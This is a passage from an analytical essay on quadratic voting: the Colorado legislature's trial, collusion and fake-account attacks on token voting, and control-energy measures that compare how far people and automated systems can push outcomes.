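For example, suppose one person values option A at 10 and two others each value option B at 4. B wins under simple majority voting, but A wins by 10 to 8 under quadratic voting, where people buy votes in proportion to how much they value an option. This happens only with a squared cost, because the price of an extra vote then rises in proportion to the votes already bought. If the cost rose with the cube of the number of votes, the number each person bought would grow only as the square root of the value, and B would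 win by about 4 to 3.2. If every vote cost the same, the person who cared most would keep buying after everyone else had stopped.

Lalley and Weyl also show that p is not quite the same for everyone. When one side is well ahead, a single person with extreme views on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result. The chance that such a person exists falls roughly as one over the number of voters, so the expected loss disappears in large groups. They assume that people buy votes independently, and they measure gains by willingness to pay, which gives rich people more weight.

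### The Colorado trial

Colorado's House Democrats gave every member the same number of credits, so wealth didn't give anyone more voting power. In April 2019, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for about $40 million, according to The Colorado Sun. The year before, each member had cast 15 equal votes, which Chris Hansen, who led the House Appropriations Committee, said produced a "big blob" of bills with similar vote totals.

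For 2019 Hansen tried quadratic voting. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 members each received 100 credits to divide among 107 bills. They voted anonymously by computer, and nobody spent all their credits on one bill. An equal pay bill came first with 60 votes, followed by what Hansen called a long tail in a Wired interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019).

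A total of 60 votes could reflect either broad or intense support. It could have come from 22 members casting one vote each and 19 casting two each, using 98 of the caucus's 4,100 credits, or from seven members casting eight or nine votes each, using 516 credits.

Party leaders then reconciled the House list with one from the Senate Democrats, who had ranked their favourite bills instead. They funded more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities. Some bills with few votes still got money, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. A proposal to legalise sports betting also ranked low, and Hansen thought members had saved their credits because they knew it would go ahead. The theory predicts this when p is close to zero, so a low total isn't good evidence of low support.

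Hansen said the vote gave "a better signal with less noise", though he also thought many of the bills would have been funded under any procedure. Rachel Zenzinger, his counterpart in the Senate, thought ranking was simpler and led to a similar outcome. The trial is decent evidence that legislators can use quadratic voting, but much weaker evidence that it improved the budget, because nobody applied two methods to the same voters and bills.

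The fixed number of credits also meant that votes could show only which bills a member cared about more than others. A member who cared twice as much about every bill as a colleague did had no more influence, because both had 100 credits. The lists of votes that a member could cast with 100 credits lie in a ball of radius 10, just as the states reachable with limited energy lie in an ellipsoid.

Colorado's legislators kept using quadratic voting until 2023, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes the method and supplied the software. In January 2024 a judge ruled that quadratic voting was lawful in itself but that the anonymous version broke the state's open meetings law (Denver District Court, *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law*, 2024). That April, Democrats used a new poll that replaced the squared cost with a limit on the number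 of choices. Each could choose up to five tax credit bills and ten of the cheaper spending bills (Colorado Politics, *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, 2024).

### Collusion and false identities

When the cost of votes is the square of their number, people can gain by trading votes. Suppose four members each have 100 credits and a pet project. Alone, each can give their project 10 votes. If they all agree to cast 5 votes for each of the four projects, every project gets 20 votes and each member still spends only 100 credits. In general, m people who trade votes this way multiply each project's votes by √m. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives the factor of √2 for two people.

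By the same arithmetic, m people with a shared goal can pay only 1/m of what one person would pay for the same number of votes. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) estimates how large a group would have to be to do serious damage in a referendum the size of California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage. If nobody expected collusion, three to seven people could be enough. It might take nearly 100 if members had to be kept from breaking the agreement, and about a thousand if other voters expected collusion and bought more votes in response. He describes these calculations as heuristic. They give little reason to think that a caucus of 41 people who see one another every day would be safe from collusion.

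Secrecy makes vote trading harder because partners can't check that the other side kept its promise. *Quadratic Payments: A Primer*, quoted in the online discussion *Quadratic voting and collusion*, recommends that voters be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to, because otherwise people could sell their votes and the system would become one dollar, one vote. The Colorado ruling makes vote trading easier, since the public record that lets citizens check on their representatives also lets trading partners check on each other.

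Voting rules other than quadratic voting also reward collusion. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* suggests considering a rule that charges v^k for v votes, for any power k. Sharing V votes equally among m people then reduces the total cost from V^k to V^k/m^(k−1). The saving is zero when k is 1 and grows with k. As k becomes very large, anything up to one vote is almost free and anything above it is unaffordable, which amounts to one person, one vote. Ordinary elections therefore reward joint action even more than quadratic voting does, and the commenter sees political parties as the open and regulated form of such joint action.

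False identities have the same effect as willing partners. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) examines blockchain-based organisations, where members vote with tokens and anyone can open any number of accounts. Under quadratic voting, an account with w tokens has √w votes, so dividing the tokens equally among n accounts gives n√(w/n) votes, or √n times as many.

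Charging a fee for each account doesn't stop an attacker from gaining votes by splitting tokens across accounts. If the fee is c tokens, an attacker with a tokens does best by leaving c tokens in every account after paying it. That makes a/(2c) accounts with √c votes each, for a total of a/(2√c). With 10,000 tokens and a fee of 0.01, the attacker gets 50,000 votes instead of the 100 that a single account would give. Doubling the tokens now doubles the votes, whereas with a single account it takes four times the tokens to double the votes.

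Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 recent proposals from five such organisations as if they had used quadratic voting. At one of them, Uniswap, an attacker could have won a $300 million vote with about $75,000 of tokens and fees, split across many accounts. The same money in a single account would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed. These figures come from a model of the worst case, not from an observed attack. An online consultation that accepts anonymous submissions is open to the same kind of attack, unlike a legislature that knows its members by name.

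### Other ways to count effort

Control energy sums the squares of the inputs, but most inputs are limited in other ways. An ordinary voter has one vote at each election and can't save it for the next. A donor's second dollar costs the same as the first. In other cases the burden comes from acting at all, as when a committee has to be convened. These limits correspond, in order, to the largest input, the sum of the inputs' absolute values, and the number of moments at which any input is active.

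In the two-node chain, what someone can reach depends on the choice of measure. A person at node 1 has two inputs. The later one moves node 1, and the earlier one moves node 2 at half strength.

| Limit on the inputs | States the person can reach |
|---|---|
| Energy of at most 1 | An ellipse with half-axes 1 and 1/2 |
| Each input at most 1 | The rectangle that just encloses the ellipse |
| Sum of at most 1 | The diamond that joins the ends of the ellipse's axes |
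| One active moment, of any size | Any distance along either axis, but nothing in between |

The rectangle, ellipse and diamond all extend 1 unit along node 1 and 0.5 along node 2. They differ when both nodes have to move. In the direction of the rectangle's corner, the person can reach (1, 0.5) with capped inputs, (0.71, 0.35) with limited energy and (0.5, 0.25) with a limited sum.

If only one outcome matters, a simpler quantity can replace the Gramian in each measure. Let g be the effect that one unit of input through a given channel at a given time has on the outcome by the deadline.

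| What is limited | Least amount that moves the outcome by y |
|---|---|
| Energy | y² divided by the sum of all g² |
| Largest input | y divided by the sum of all effects g, ignoring signs |
| Sum of inputs | y divided by the largest single effect g, ignoring its sign |
| Active moments, with each input capped | The fewest effects that add up to y at full strength |

With several outcomes, no single matrix gives the minimum input for every target. A computer can minimise the largest input or the sum by solving a linear programme for each target. Minimising the number of active inputs is usually intractable because it means searching through combinations. Ballotta and colleagues explain that engineers typically minimise the sum instead, which tends to leave many inputs at zero. "Hands-off control" applies this idea to time by keeping the input off for as long as possible.

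The best plan also depends on how the inputs are totalled. If their squares are added, the best plan uses every channel in proportion to its effect. If the amounts themselves are added, the best plan puts everything into the most effective channel at the most effective moment, and the other channels add nothing to what the actor can achieve.

Real campaigns don't spend all their money in one place, partly because the effect of extra money diminishes. If spending s dollars produces a push of √s, then a push of u costs u² dollars, and the Gramian's squared cost correctly measures money. More generally, if the push is s^β, the cost is u^(1/β). A campaign could estimate β by varying its spending at random across similar districts. If four times the money produced twice the effect, the squared cost would fit, and if it produced four times the effect, the plain sum would fit. The persuasion experiments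 in the previous section can't settle this, because the effect of one conversation doesn't determine how much a tenth conversation adds.

Fixed election dates also limit how much voters can steer. Suppose a variable keeps half its value each year, and a machine can push it by up to 1 every year, while voters can do so only every fourth year. Just after an election, voters' pushes from the last three elections can have moved the variable by at most 1.07, compared with about 2 for the machine over the same twelve years. Three years later, the voters' figure has fallen to 0.13, while the machine's is still about 2. The machine's advantage therefore grows from a factor of about 2 to 15 between elections, although neither side's powers have changed. To calculate a voter's Gramian, an analyst has to leave out the terms for years without an election.

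### Attention as a stock of hours

The total hours of attention a person can spend across all issues are capped each day, and unused hours don't carry over. If every hour spent on a channel in a given day is equally effective, a person can move an outcome furthest by putting each day's hours into that day's best channel. The maximum total effect is the sum of those daily effects.

Every message takes time to write and time to read. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debaters, and their messages were over five times as long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 13 seconds to read a debater's message and 71 seconds to read an AI system's. At these rates, one debater can occupy a single reader for about a seventh of the time, while one AI system can keep at least 70 readers fully occupied.

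Writing time is a poor measure of the machine's influence because that influence is limited by readers' time. Once a reader is fully occupied, a system gains nothing by writing ten times faster. A comparison in dollars would also have to include wages, computing, supervision and the cost of reaching people, most of which writing speed doesn't measure.

### Spreading a push and copying a channel

Suppose a variable keeps everything added to it, and someone wants to raise it by 10. They can add 10 in one period or 1 in each of ten periods.

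| Measure | All at once | Spread over ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 100 | 10 |
| Money | 10 | 10 |
| Largest input | 10 | 1 |
| Active moments | 1 | 10 |

Spreading the push cuts the energy by a factor of ten but saves no money. Using finer time steps can have the same effect. If one party's inputs are recorded daily and another's hourly, the second party can split a day's push into 24 equal pieces and appear to need a twenty-fourth of the energy, so comparing the two requires the same time step for both.

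Copying a channel works in the same way. If one unit of input is split equally over m identical channels, each carries 1/m, so the energy is m times 1/m², or 1/m, while the money spent is still 1. An actor who opens 100 identical accounts therefore has a Gramian 100 times as large, even if the accounts share one budget and reach the same people.

In the previous section, 1,000 automated inputs needed a hundredth as much energy as 10 human inputs to move the average opinion. But if each unit of input costs a dollar, both groups spend the same amount.

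Sometimes copying does add capacity. How much depends on which limit binds:

| What is limited | How far m identical channels can push, compared with one |
|---|---|
| Total money | Equally far |
| Total energy | √m times as far |
| The input through each channel | m times as far |

If a website allows each account one post a day, 100 accounts can post 100 times as much as one. Squaring the inputs is appropriate only if returns diminish separately in each channel and start afresh in each period. Ten advertisements to ten different towns may meet that condition, but ten accounts that repeat a message to the same followers probably don't, because the first account's posts reduce the returns from the second's.

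### Exchange rates and budgets

Making an input's unit c times as large multiplies its Gramian by c², so the choice of units can determine whether people or machines appear to have more capacity. Suppose an hour of a volunteer's time moves an outcome by 0.2, and a dollar spent on automated messages moves it by 0.01. Over one step, the Gramian for people, W_H, is 0.04 and the Gramian for the machine, W_A, is 0.0001, so people seem to have 400 times the capacity. Recording the volunteer's time in minutes divides W_H by 3,600, which makes the machine seem to have nine times the capacity of people.

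A wage could convert hours into dollars. At $30 an hour, a dollar of the volunteer's time moves the outcome by 0.0067, so the machine is 1.5 times as effective per dollar and its Gramian is 2.25 times as large. But an unpaid volunteer has no wage, and a different hourly rate would change both ratios. Votes are even harder to convert into dollars, because selling them is illegal in most elections. Bennett and colleagues could put a price on an attack only because the votes they studied come from tokens that people buy and sell.

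Knowing the exchange rate still doesn't tell an analyst how much each side has to spend. If the volunteers have 10 hours and the machine's owner has $1,000, and returns don't diminish, the volunteers can move the outcome by 2 and the machine can move it by 10. These distances are the same whether the time is in hours or minutes. With a squared cost, people with an energy budget E_H can reach every state that satisfies

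x^T W_H^-1 x ≤ E_H.

Changing the unit of their input multiplies W_H by c² and divides E_H by c², so the set of reachable states stays the same. We can therefore compare what each side can reach with its own budget without an exchange rate. We need a rate only to compare the two sides' efficiency or to predict the effect of moving resources from one to the other.

The comparison also works when the two sides face different kinds of limit. Suppose there are two outcomes, and one unit of input moves either outcome by 1. People can push each outcome by at most 1, as with a separate vote on each. A machine has 1.5 units of money to divide between them. People can raise both outcomes by 1, which would cost the machine 2 units, while the machine can raise one outcome by 1.5, which people can't do. Neither side's reachable set contains the other's, so anyone who calls one side more capable has to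 say which outcomes they care about.

An input budget depends on rules as well as resources. If a public consultation counts every submission, a machine with 1,000 accounts can supply 1,000 times as much input as a citizen with one. If the organisers instead verify identities and count each person once, the machine's owner can supply only as much as any other citizen, even though the machine's messages are as persuasive as before and cost no more to write.
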